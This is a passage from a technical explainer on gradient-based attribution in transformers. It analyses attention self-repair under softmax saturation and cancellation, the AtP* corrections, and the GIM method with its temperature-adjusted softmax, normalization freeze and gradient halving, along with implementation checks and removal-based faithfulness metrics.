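The formula shows that the gradient can be tiny for two reasons. In saturation, one weight is close to 1, so every product *s_j s_k* of two different weights is close to 0. In cancellation, several positions share the attention, but their contributions are nearly equal, so the differences *g_j* − *g_k* are close to 0. The "blue" example is a case of cancellation. In an example of saturation, the scores are (8, 0, 0), which gives the first position a weight of 0.9993, and the contributions are (1, 0, 0).

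| | Saturation | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | (8, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Contributions | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Gradient for the first score | 0.0007 | 0.030 |
| Estimated drop from lowering the first score to 0 | 0.005 | 0.059 |
| True drop from lowering the first score to 0 | 0.666 | 0.043 |
| Drop from removing the first position | 0.999 | 0.056 |
| Drop from removing the first two positions | 0.999 | 0.937 |

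Under saturation, the gradient underestimates the effect of ablating a single position. The position matters a great deal, but the softmax is flat at the current score, so a small change has little effect. Patching the position would expose the error. Under cancellation, the gradient is approximately right about a single ablation, though slightly too high. The softmax here behaves like the OR function from earlier, so patching one position at a time would confirm that neither copy of "blue" matters much on its own.

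A head can be very selective without being saturated in this sense. With scores of (8, 8, 0), the first two weights are both almost exactly 0.5, far from the flat parts of the curve. But the gradient with respect to each of those two scores is about 0.00008, about 350 times smaller than with scores of (2, 2, 0), because almost no attention is left for a position that contributes something different. The gradient cancels more completely as a head concentrates its attention on a redundant group of positions.

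### Proposition 3.1

Edin and colleagues state the cancellation condition formally, using a threshold ε close to zero and the set *I* of positions with attention weights above ε.

**Assumption 1.** All positions in *I* make about the same contribution, so *g_j* ≈ *g_k* ≈ *c* for all *j* and *k* in *I*.

**Proposition 3.1.** Under this assumption, ∂z/∂a_j ≈ 0 for every *j* in *I*.

To prove it, split the sum in the formula into two parts:

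∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_{k in I} s_k (g_j − g_k) + s_j Σ_{k not in I} s_k (g_j − g_k)

Every difference in the first part is close to zero by assumption. The weights in the second part are all below ε, and if their sum is also small, that part is close to zero too, which completes the proof.

The condition on the total matters for long prompts. A thousand positions with a weight of 0.0005 each are far below a threshold of 0.01, but together they receive half of the attention. If they contribute something different from the positions in *I*, the gradient needn't be small. Let δ be the total weight outside *I*, and suppose the contributions inside *I* all equal *c*. The first part then vanishes, and the size of the gradient is at most *s_j* · δ · *D*, where *D* is the largest difference between *c* and a contribution outside *I*. With a threshold of 0.1, *I* contains the two copies of "blue", δ is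 0.063 and *D* is 1. The bound is 0.468 · 0.063 · 1 ≈ 0.030, which equals the gradient in the example.

The assumption is about each position's contribution to the target, not its value vector. Two positions can contain quite different information and still meet the assumption if they contribute equally to the target. For example, a head that attends to "wonderful" and "engaging" in a film review might meet it.

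### Other kinds of self-repair

Researchers knew of several kinds of self-repair before this one. They usually detect self-repair by comparing what a component adds directly to a logit (its direct effect) with how much that logit drops when the component is ablated. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, something later in the model has made up for the other 0.3.

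**Backup heads** take over when an earlier head stops working. Wang and colleagues first reported them in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, and suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so a model trained with it can benefit from backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). On 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed substantially more to the answer, while the contributions of most other attention layers hardly changed.

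**Erasing neurons** reduce the effect of earlier components, and do so less when those components are ablated. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues found erasure in late MLP layers, and estimated that erasure and backup together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where both effects were strongest. Attention backup mattered more for ablations in earlier layers. By layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLP layers.

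Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced the erasure to small groups of neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. They selected the tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest, so these figures are not averages over ordinary text. Which neurons compensated also varied from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the selected tokens.

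**Normalization rescaling**, described earlier, occurs even if no other component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat this as a rough figure because self-repair varies widely between tokens. Self-repair sometimes exceeds the head's original effect, so the model does better without the head. Rescaling also depends on the baseline that replaces the head's output. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, rescaling amplified the remaining logits on 91% of tokens when the baseline was activations from other text, and on all of them when it was zero.

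Attention self-repair is most like normalization rescaling. Both happen because the model divides by a total that shrinks when something is removed, and neither requires a learned backup. Rushing and Nanda suspect that much of what looks like deliberate repair may be a side effect of this kind. Unlike normalization, which rescales the whole residual stream, the softmax shifts attention between positions within a single head. The compensation is therefore complete before the head writes to the residual stream, so freezing all later components doesn't prevent it.

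These kinds of self-repair also affect gradients differently. A neuron that always subtracts 70% of what a head adds will do the same for a tiny change, so the plain gradient includes its response and gives the head 0.3 instead of 1.0. Such responses may be common in ordinary text. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2 but not GPT-2. The reversal grows roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution and occurs without any ablation. A backup head that starts working only when the main head is entirely absent hides the main head from an ablation, but the gradient on the original prompt may still show that the main head matters. A single ablation and the gradient both miss the effect when there is attention cancellation.

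### How common the condition is

To look for attention self-repair in real models, Edin and colleagues searched for sets of attention weights that meet Assumption 1. Each set contains the weights one head gives to all positions when it computes its output at one position. For every input, they took these steps:

1. Run the model forward and backward, and rank all attention weights by *g_j s_j*, the weight times its contribution.
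2. Keep the sets that contain at least one weight in the top 1%.
3. Of these, keep the sets with at least two weights above ε = 0.01.
4. Calculate the coefficient of variation of *g* over the positions above ε, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Count the set as self-repair if the result is below 0.1.

They found such cases in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Prompt length probably explains part of that range, because the average prompt length in their datasets ranges from 78 to 1,184 tokens and longer prompts have more sets of weights to search.

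The condition is common by these numbers, but they don't measure how much it distorts the final attributions. The selection rule nearly guarantees small gradients, so finding them in the selected cases adds no evidence. For example, suppose two positions each have a weight of 0.5, and their contributions lie 10% above and below their mean, at the limit of the rule. The gradient for each score is then only 5% of the mean contribution. The guarantee can fail when a long tail of small weights adds up to a lot, which the rule doesn't check for. Even if the gradient at one head is far too small, the final score of a token or component also includes its routes through values, MLP blocks and other heads.

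The rule also excludes some cases that should count, including the "blue" example. The weight on "The" is 0.063, above the 0.01 threshold, so all three positions are in *I*. Their contributions of 1, 1 and 0 have a coefficient of variation of about 0.7, seven times the limit. A head that divides its attention between two redundant words and an attention sink would usually be excluded for the same reason. Redundancy could therefore hide important attention scores more often than the count indicates.

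A second experiment provides better evidence. For the cases they had selected, Edin and colleagues ablated the two largest attention scores separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. In the "blue" example, the joint effect was 0.937 and the sum was 0.112. The selection rule doesn't guarantee this result, because the attention could have moved to a third position with the same contribution, and then the joint effect would also have been close to zero.

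They calculated the effects from the change in Σ_k *g_k s_k*, holding the contributions fixed, instead of running the rest of the model. This keeps backup heads and erasing neurons from obscuring what happens inside the softmax. It also means the experiment measures a change in one head's estimated contribution, and the effect on the model's answer could be smaller or larger.

Ablating pairs can still miss redundancy in larger groups. With scores of (2, 2, 2, 0) and contributions of (1, 1, 1, 0), removing two of the redundant positions lowers the output by only 0.076, while removing all three lowers it by 0.957. Testing every group is infeasible for long prompts. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for model components in general, a complete account of *n* interacting parts would take 2^n forward passes.

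### What AtP* corrects

Kramár and colleagues had already found that attention scores cause problems for attribution patching. Their method, AtP*, corrects for saturation and for a different kind of cancellation.

The first correction, for queries and keys, is to recompute the softmax with the counterfactual query or key and multiply the actual change in the attention weights by *g*. AtP* then uses a linear approximation only for the part of the model after the softmax. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

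For a key, this is cheap because changing the key at position *t* changes only one score in each set of weights. The other weights keep their proportions to one another, so there is no need to recompute them individually. If the weight at *t* changes by Δ*s_t*, the estimated change in the target is

(Δs_t / (1 − s_t)) · (g_t − ḡ)

AtP* adds up these estimates over all the positions that attend to *t*.

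In the saturated example, when the first key is replaced so that its score falls from 8 to 0, the key correction gives the correct drop of 0.666, whereas the plain gradient gives 0.005. In the "blue" example, when the first score falls from 2 to 0, the correction again gives the correct drop, 0.043, and the plain gradient gives a slightly larger 0.059. The correction fixes saturation but not cancellation, because it changes only the first factor of the formula, and cancellation comes from the second, *g_t* − *ḡ*. An early version of the GIM paper objected that AtP* ignores the normalization in the softmax, but this formula does include the attention that moves to other positions.

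The query correction can do more, because one query determines the scores of all positions. Suppose the counterfactual query changes the scores from (2, 2, 0) to (0, 0, 2). The target falls by 0.724. The corrected estimate matches this exactly, while the plain gradient gives 0.237. Both copies of "blue" lose attention together, so neither can compensate for the other's loss. This works only for components that act through the query, and only if the counterfactual prompt moves the head's attention away from the whole redundant group.

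Kramár and colleagues tested the corrections on Pythia-12B. Their prompt named Barcelona as the city and asked for the country, and the counterfactual prompt was about Beijing. Many of the important components that attribution patching had ranked too low were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot, as expected from saturation. The query-key correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components.

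GradDrop, the second correction, deals with effects that cancel between routes through the model. In the earlier example, a component had a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.9, and its estimated score was 0.01 instead of 0.1. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then sums the absolute values of the resulting scores and divides by the number of layers minus one.

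Suppose the model has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives a score of 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other 22 gives 0.01 as before. The result is (1.0 + 22 · 0.01) / 23 ≈ 0.053, about five times the original estimate. This is only half of the true effect, but it may be enough for a researcher to notice the component.

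The evidence that GradDrop works by undoing this cancellation is mixed. Of the three neurons whose estimates it most clearly improved, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, so later layers must have cancelled most of those effects. The third had no direct effect. The benefit also shrank when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, since routes that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. They recommend the full AtP* for single pairs of prompts. For larger sets, they recommend only the query-key correction for attention components.

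GradDrop doesn't solve cancellation inside the softmax. If two positions have the same value vector, their contributions (∂z/∂o) · *v* are equal whatever gradient arrives at the head's output. Blocking a later layer changes that gradient, but it changes both contributions equally, so their difference stays zero.

Later work still focuses on saturation. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it as the known failure of edge attribution patching that EAP-IG reduces. *EAP-GP* (2025) argues that the straight path of EAP-IG can still cross flat regions, and builds a model-dependent path to avoid them. Path methods can also help with cancellation if the redundant positions change together. For example, applying integrated gradients to the scores along a straight path from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 0) gives each copy of "blue" 0.135, more than twice the 0.059 from the plain gradient. The two add up to 0.270,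 the true effect of lowering both scores to zero. GIM is meant to capture such joint effects in a single backward pass by computing the gradient from a flatter softmax.

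## Running GIM step by step

GIM follows the same procedure as edge attribution patching (EAP) and changes only some of the local derivatives in the backward pass.

### The algorithm

Edin and colleagues score the edge from component *i* to a later component *j* as follows:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the output *ã_i* of every component.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store every output *a_i*. Also store the scale factor σ at each normalization layer (‖*h*‖/√*d* in Llama) and the attention scores of every head.
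3. Run the backward pass from the target score *z* with three changes. At each normalization layer, treat σ as a constant and divide the gradient by it. At each attention softmax, use the derivative of a flatter softmax. At each product of two computed quantities, divide the gradient by two. Use the ordinary derivative everywhere else.
4. Compute the score *I_ij* = (*a_i* − *ã_i*) · δ_j, where δ_j is the modified gradient at the input of component *j*.

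Step 3 applies to the two products in attention and the one in the gated MLP. A learned matrix also multiplies its input, but the matrix is the same for every prompt, so no credit is split between them and step 3 does not halve the gradient.

Only steps 1 and 4 use the counterfactual prompt, so we can try several counterfactual prompts with one backward pass. The modified gradient is therefore the same for all of them, even if one would change a head's attention a lot and another would not change it at all.

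### The flatter softmax

The ordinary gradient for an attention score is *s_j*(*g_j* − *ḡ*), where *g_j* is the contribution of position *j* and *ḡ* is the attention-weighted average contribution. Temperature-adjusted softmax gradients (TSG) keep this formula but use different weights. With a temperature *T* above 1, the rule is

s′ = softmax(a / T)
gradient for a_j = s′_j (g_j − Σ_k s′_k g_k)

The forward pass still uses the ordinary weights *s*. At *T* = 2, each flatter weight is proportional to the square root of the ordinary one, so large weights shrink and small ones grow.

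In the example with two copies of "blue" and one "The", the scores are (2, 2, 0) and the contributions are (1, 1, 0). The ordinary weights are about (0.468, 0.468, 0.063), and the flatter ones are about (0.422, 0.422, 0.155). The flatter weights put more on "The", which contributes nothing, so less of the gradient for each "blue" cancels. That gradient rises from 0.030 to 0.422 · 0.155 ≈ 0.066.

This rule leaves unclear whether to include a factor of 1/*T*. The chain rule would add that factor if the model computed softmax(*a*/*T*), making the gradient 0.033 instead of 0.066. The first version of the paper, *GIM*, describes TSG as recomputing the softmax at a higher temperature before taking the gradient, which could mean either. PyHealth, an open-source library for health-care models, leaves the factor out in its own version of GIM. According to a comment in its code, this matches the function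 `softmax_tsg` in the code released with the paper, so 0.066 is the right number.

Leaving the factor out also means that TSG uses the ordinary softmax derivative, taken at *a*/*T* instead of *a*. This point lies on the straight line from scores of zero, where the head attends equally to every position, to the actual scores. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the whole line, while TSG at *T* = 2 takes it only at the midpoint. For the "blue" example, integrated gradients gave each copy 0.135, and TSG gives 2 · 0.066 ≈ 0.131.

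The next table compares the estimates for several changes to the attention scores. The contributions are (1, 1, 0) throughout, and the estimates leave out the halving rule to isolate the softmax.

| Change in scores | True drop in the target | Ordinary gradient | TSG | TSG with 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) to (0, 2, 0) | 0.043 | 0.059 | 0.131 | 0.066 |
| (2, 2, 0) to (0, 0, 0) | 0.270 | 0.119 | 0.262 | 0.131 |
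| (2, 2, 0) to (0, 0, 2) | 0.724 | 0.237 | 0.525 | 0.262 |
| (8, 8, 0) to (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0.072 | 0.036 |

TSG's estimate is much closer than the ordinary gradient's when both copies of "blue" lose attention, but it is three times too high when only one copy changes. In the last row, the estimate is still far too low, because the midpoint (4, 4, 0) gives "The" a weight of less than 0.01. The right temperature depends on the head and the prompt, but GIM uses the same one for all of them.

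TSG also reduces the error from saturation. In the earlier example with scores of (8, 0, 0), the true drop is 0.666. TSG predicts a drop of 0.273, while the ordinary gradient predicts 0.005.

### Where a higher temperature doesn't help

Suppose every position contributes the same amount *c*. The flatter weights sum to one, so the average contribution is *c* at any temperature, and the gradient is

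s′_j (c − c · Σ_k s′_k) = s′_j (c − c) = 0

Changing the temperature does not change this, nor should it, because when all positions contribute equally, the head adds *c* to the target however it divides its attention. Even changing all the scores together has no effect. TSG can recover a joint effect only if some position outside the redundant group contributes a different amount.

A higher temperature can shrink the gradient. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens. Two copies of "blue" have scores of 8, and the other 998 tokens have scores of 0 and contribute nothing. The ordinary weight on each copy is 0.428. At *T* = 2 it falls to 0.049, because the many small weights grow and add up to 90% of the attention. The gradient for each copy then falls from 0.061 to 0.044. TSG therefore doesn't always amplify the scores of redundant positions, and its effect on a head depends partly on prompt length.

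### Credit through one attention layer

The three changes act on different operations, so the gradient along a path through the model is multiplied by a factor for each changed operation on that path. To follow the changes through a layer, suppose the head in the "blue" example has a query of 2, keys of (1, 1, 0), values of (1, 1, 0) and a gradient of 1 at its output. The attention scores are then (2, 2, 0), as before.

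The backward pass first reaches the product of attention weights and values, and halves the gradient for both. The value at each "blue" gets 0.468 / 2 = 0.234. The attention weights get (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is half of their contributions. The flatter softmax turns these into a gradient of 0.033 for the score of each "blue". At the product of queries and keys, the backward pass halves the gradient again, so each key gets 2 · 0.033 / 2 = 0.033. In total, the value route keeps 1/2 of its gradient and the query and key routes each keep 1/4, not counting the effect of the softmax derivative.

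Multiplying each gradient by the input, with a baseline of zero, gives these scores:

| Input to the head | Plain gradient | Halving only | GIM | GIM with 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of both "blue" tokens | 0.937 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Keys of both "blue" tokens | 0.119 | 0.030 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| Query | 0.119 | 0.030 | 0.066 | 0.033 |

With plain gradients, the query and keys together get about 25% as much credit as the values. Halving alone reduces this ratio to 13%, and adding TSG raises it to 28%. In this example, TSG roughly cancels the halving rule's effect on the balance between where the head attends and what it copies. With the factor 1/*T*, TSG would raise the ratio only to 14%. Anyone who reimplements GIM with PyTorch's automatic derivative of softmax(*a*/2) gets this weaker version by accident.

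The gradients for the query, keys and values then pass back through their weight matrices and add up at each position of the block's normalized input. Normalization freeze divides each sum by that position's σ, which scales the three routes equally but changes how much credit arrives through the block compared with the residual connection that skips it.

If we set *T* to 1, GIM becomes almost the same as AttnLRP, except that it has no identity rule at activation functions.

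### Scoring tokens

For token attributions, Edin and colleagues replace the counterfactual prompt with the embedding of a token that represents a space. The score of token *i* is

(x_i − x̃) · δ_i

where *x_i* is the token's embedding, *x̃* is the embedding of the space, and δ_i is the modified gradient at that embedding. This version needs no counterfactual run.

For the kettle prompt, we would run the modified backward pass from the logit difference to the twelve embeddings. A token that is a single space always scores zero, even if the model uses it, for example to read indentation in code.

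A token's score combines all the effects of its embedding across every layer, including those through value, query and key inputs. An edge score can isolate one route, such as the one from an early head into the key input of a later head. In the "blue" example, TSG more than doubles the score of an edge into the key input and leaves an edge into the value input unchanged. A token's score includes both kinds of route, so it would change much less if most of its credit came through the values.

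### Choosing the temperature

Edin and colleagues chose *T* = 2 using one model, Gemma-2 2B, on two datasets, FEVER (judging whether a document supports a claim) and HateXplain (judging whether a Twitter post contains hate speech). They evaluated token attributions by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop in the output as they replace more and more tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the same average when they start with the lowest-ranked tokens, so lower is better.

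After choosing the temperature, they tried values from 1 to 100 on five models and six datasets. A temperature of 1 switches TSG off. Averaging their results over the six datasets shows how much each model gains from raising the temperature to 2:

| Model | Change in comprehensiveness | Change in sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.00 | −0.01 |
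| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | −0.04 | +0.05 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | +0.04 | −0.13 |

Four models improve slightly on at least one measure, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B gets worse on both. More than half of the large improvement in sufficiency for Qwen-2.5 3B comes from HateXplain, where the score fell from 0.91 to 0.51. Even on the two combinations the researchers used to choose the temperature, comprehensiveness rose only from 0.39 to 0.42 and from 0.63 to 0.64.

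The effect of a high temperature varies by model. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, raising *T* from 2 to 100 lowers comprehensiveness from 0.72 to 0.65 for Llama-3.2 3B, leaves it at 0.69 for Llama-3.2 1B, and raises it from 0.59 to 0.61 for Gemma-2 2B. The first version of the paper concluded that each combination of model and dataset has a best temperature and that high temperatures make the results worse, but of these three models, only Llama-3.2 3B scores lower at *T* = 100.

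These flat results are surprising because at *T* = 100, a position whose score is 10 points higher than another's gets only about 10% more weight, so the softmax derivative contains almost no information about where the head attended. If the attributions do just as well at this temperature, the token tests on these models barely distinguish a good softmax derivative from a crude one. They are a weak basis for choosing between *T* = 2 and nearby values.

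The published sweep also probably contains a copying error. The results for *T* = 1.5 and *T* = 2.5 are identical to two decimals for every model and dataset, but those for *T* = 2 differ. It seems best to ignore the two identical rows.

### What each change adds

Edin and colleagues tested combinations of the three changes by adding them to gradient times input, and also by removing one at a time from GIM. These are the comprehensiveness scores on SciFact, which asks whether scientific abstracts support claims about COVID-19:

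| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| TSG only | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| GIM | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| GIM without halving | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GIM without the freeze | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GIM without TSG | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

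Removing the halving rule lowers the score by at least 0.14 for every model. Removing the freeze lowers it for four models and makes no difference for Qwen-2.5 3B. Removing TSG changes each score by at most 0.04, and two models score higher without it.

The other datasets show a similar pattern. On BoolQ, removing halving lowers the score for Gemma-2 2B from 0.59 to 0.09, no better than gradient times input. On FEVER, removing TSG raises the score for Qwen-2.5 1.5B from 0.51 to 0.62. Over all 30 combinations of model and dataset, TSG improves comprehensiveness in 17, worsens it in 9 and leaves it unchanged in 4, with an average gain of about 0.01. It improves sufficiency in 20 combinations and worsens it in 9.

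Compounding over layers may explain why the halving rule and the freeze depend on each other. With the scale frozen, the output of a gated MLP is roughly quadratic in its input, so gradient times input counts that output about twice. A route through ten such blocks would count about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times, and long routes would outweigh short ones. Halving keeps the count near one. Without the freeze, ordinary normalization removes much of the credit before it builds up, but it also removes real contributions. The researchers acknowledge that they have no deeper theory of why each change helps, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

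Edin and colleagues conclude that all three changes contribute to GIM's faithfulness. The evidence is strong for halving and good for the freeze, at least outside Qwen-2.5 3B. For TSG, it supports a small average benefit that varies by model. This matters because TSG is the only new change of the three. Without it, GIM is so similar to AttnLRP that their SciFact scores differ by at most 0.02 on all four models where the researchers ran both.

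The researchers suggested that the poor results on Qwen-2.5 1.5B might be due to its gradients, which are about 100 times larger than those of the other models, though they had no definite evidence. Size alone seems unlikely to explain the results. TSG is linear in the contributions, so multiplying all of them by 100 multiplies every score by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged. More plausible causes are a numerical problem or something about how the contributions differ between positions.

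There is more direct evidence that TSG works as intended inside the softmax. For attention scores that met their condition for self-repair, Edin and colleagues measured the effect of ablating the two largest scores together. TSG came closer to this joint effect than the ordinary gradient or the sum of the two separate effects. The same was true for groups of three scores, and with stricter or looser thresholds for selecting cases. But better estimates inside selected heads don't guarantee better attributions. The researchers caution that they can't establish that correcting self-repair is what improves faithfulness, since a higher temperature also changes the backward pass in other ways, such as shifting the balance towards queries and keys.

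All these ablations used token attributions, so they provide little evidence about how much TSG helps in finding circuits. In a circuit, the edges into query and key inputs have their own scores, and TSG can change their ranking. TSG may matter more for circuits than for tokens, but showing this would require the same kind of ablation on edges.

### Cost

GIM takes about as much compute as EAP. It adds one more softmax per attention head in the backward pass, some divisions by two, and a stored σ for each position at each normalization layer. Freezing the scale saves a little work because the backward pass skips one of the two terms in the derivative. In total, GIM takes about as much compute as four forward passes for a pair of prompts, or three for token attributions.

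For the first version of the paper, Edin and colleagues ran everything on one 80 GB A100 GPU. The token and self-repair experiments each took less than an hour for the smaller models and two to three hours for the larger ones. Most of that time was spent testing the attributions, since a removal test needs many forward passes per prompt. Their comparison of component scores took much longer because integrated gradients took about half a day per dataset, and several days for some models.

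### The released package

Corti, the health-care AI company where Edin works, released GIM as an open-source Python package. Version 0.1.4 offers two ways to use it. One is the function `gim.explain()`, which returns one score per token. By default, it explains the model's top prediction at the last position. The user can specify a baseline token or pass in the tokenizer, in which case the function automatically selects one.

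The alternative is a wrapper, `gim.GIM(model)`, which modifies every backward pass that runs inside it. This is the version to use for EAP, and also for a target such as the logit of "no" minus the logit of "yes", because `gim.explain()` accepts only a single target token. The package's example runs the backward pass from the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the correct token becomes more probable. Its scores therefore have the opposite sign from scores for a logit, and a component that supports the answer gets a negative score.

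Both take the same settings:

| Setting | Default | Value that switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| `freeze_norm` | True | False |
| `softmax_temperature` | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| `q_scale` | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| `k_scale` | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| `v_scale` | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The scales of 0.25 and 0.5 are the factors from the trace above. The package multiplies the gradients of the queries, keys and values by them once, which has the same effect as halving at each product.

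The paper's algorithm halves the gradient at the third product, the one in the gated MLP, but the package has no setting for this, and the package's description of its method doesn't mention it. This makes no difference for GPT-2, which has no gated MLP, but the package may not reproduce the published method for Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Corti's claim that the package is compatible with any transformer-based model is about whether it runs, not whether it applies every rule.

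LayerNorm involves a smaller discrepancy. LRP methods freeze only the standard deviation σ and keep the subtraction of the mean in the backward pass. The first version of the GIM paper instead divides the gradient by σ, and PyHealth's code treats the mean as a constant too. A component that adds the same amount to every dimension then gets credit, although LayerNorm removes its contribution. Models with RMSNorm don't have this problem.

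### The PyHealth adaptation

PyHealth adapted GIM for models of patient records, including transformers and StageNet, a recurrent network. The default temperature is again 2. PyHealth halves the gradient at each of the two attention products, which gives the same factors of 1/2 and 1/4. It omits the rule for gated MLPs because its transformer has no gated MLPs.

The scores mean something different, however, because PyHealth sums the entries of the modified gradient for each token without multiplying them by the difference between the embedding and a baseline. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with *x* = (2, 1), a gradient of (1, −1) and a baseline of zero, the attribution was 1, but the sum of the gradient's entries is 0. That sum measures how the output would respond to a small equal increase in every dimension of the embedding, which doesn't correspond to removing or replacing the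 token.

The code also does less for StageNet than its description claims. According to the description, GIM temporarily replaces all softmax modules, but the function that makes the replacements searches only for attention modules and LayerNorm. A plain StageNet has neither, so GIM returns ordinary gradients for it without an error message.

### What changed after the first version

Both versions of the paper use the same three rules and the same temperature of 2. The first version, from May 2025, focused mostly on token attributions. It tested component scores one layer at a time, using each layer's average activation as the baseline. The current version focuses mainly on circuits and adds the explicit algorithm for scoring edges and an evaluation on the MIB benchmark.

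The self-repair experiment also became stricter. The first version selected attention scores only by the size of their contribution, while the current version also requires the attended positions to contribute similar amounts. The ablation tables now report standard deviations and mark statistically significant differences. Because the two versions measured different things, it matters which one a quoted result comes from, especially for circuits.

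### Checks before trusting the scores

An error in a modified backward pass is easy to miss because the code usually still runs and returns a list of scores. A few quick tests catch most mistakes.

The first step is to compare the logits inside and outside the wrapper. GIM must not change the forward pass, so they should agree up to rounding. If they differ, the forward pass is probably using the flatter softmax, and the scores describe a different model.

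The next step is to switch off all three changes, using the values in the table of settings, and compare the gradients with those of the unwrapped model. They should match, and running EAP with them should give exactly the plain EAP scores. If the gradients match on GPT-2 but not on a Llama model, that suggests the code halves the gradient in the gated MLP without offering a setting for it. Another way to check is to turn off only the freeze and look at the gradient at the up-projection of the last MLP, which should be exactly half the ordinary gradient if the code applies this halving and equal to it otherwise.

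The next step is to switch on one change at a time and confirm that each one alters the gradients. This check would have exposed the StageNet problem. It also catches failures in models that compute attention in one fused operation for speed, where there may be no separate softmax for the code to replace.

The softmax rule needs its own test because neither of the previous two shows whether the code includes the factor 1/*T*, which the rule omits. For scores of (2, 2, 0), an incoming gradient of (1, 1, 0) and *T* = 2, the result should be about (0.066, 0.066, −0.131), and the three numbers should sum to zero. If each is half as large, the code has kept the factor. An incoming gradient of (1, 1, 1) should give zeros at every temperature.

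## Testing token attributions by removing tokens

Passing those checks shows that the code computes GIM correctly, but not that the scores are faithful. The usual test of token attributions is to remove tokens in order of their scores and measure how the output changes. If high scores mark the tokens the model relied on, removing the top-ranked tokens should change the output quickly, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should barely change it.

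### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the scores used to choose GIM's temperature. In the original version, comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the predicted class when we remove the important tokens. Sufficiency is the drop when we keep only the important tokens. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Any cutoff for "important" is arbitrary, so *ERASER* averages the drops for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens.

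Edin and colleagues average over every cutoff instead:

1. Rank the *N* tokens of the prompt from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top-ranked token with a space, then the top two, and so on until only spaces remain. Run the model after each replacement.
3. Record each drop in the output as a fraction of the original output.
4. Average the *N* drops. This is comprehensiveness.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from the bottom of the ranking. This average is sufficiency.

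If *f*(*x*) is the output on the full prompt and *x*^(i) is the prompt with the first *i* tokens in the removal order replaced, both scores have the form

(1/N) Σ_{i=1..N} (f(x) − f(x^(i))) / f(x)

and differ only in the order. Plotting the output against the number of replaced tokens gives a removal curve, either most-relevant-first or least-relevant-first. The average drop is the area above this curve, so researchers call it the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

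For example, suppose a model scores the four-token review "quite funny, truly moving" (ignoring the comma) by adding up fixed contributions: 0.1 for "quite", 0.4 for "funny", 0.2 for "truly" and 0.3 for "moving". The output is 1.0 on the full review and 0 on four spaces. An attribution that reports these contributions exactly gives the following drops:

| Tokens replaced | Most relevant first | Drop | Least relevant first | Drop |
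|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | funny | 0.4 | quite | 0.1 |
| 2 | + moving | 0.7 | + truly | 0.3 |
| 3 | + truly | 0.9 | + moving | 0.6 |
| 4 | + quite | 1.0 | + funny | 1.0 |
| Average | Comprehensiveness | 0.75 | Sufficiency | 0.50 |

The two averages add up to 1.25 for any ranking of these tokens. Removing the top *k* tokens in one run and the remaining 4 − *k* in another removes every token once, so in an additive model the two drops add up to the whole output. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency then contain the same information, and computing both is useful only because tokens interact in real models. Random rankings would average 0.625 on each.

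Both scores depend only on how the attributions rank the tokens, so multiplying every attribution by ten changes neither score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares them with a third criterion, infidelity, which depends on the sizes of the attributions because it measures how well they approximate the actual changes in output.

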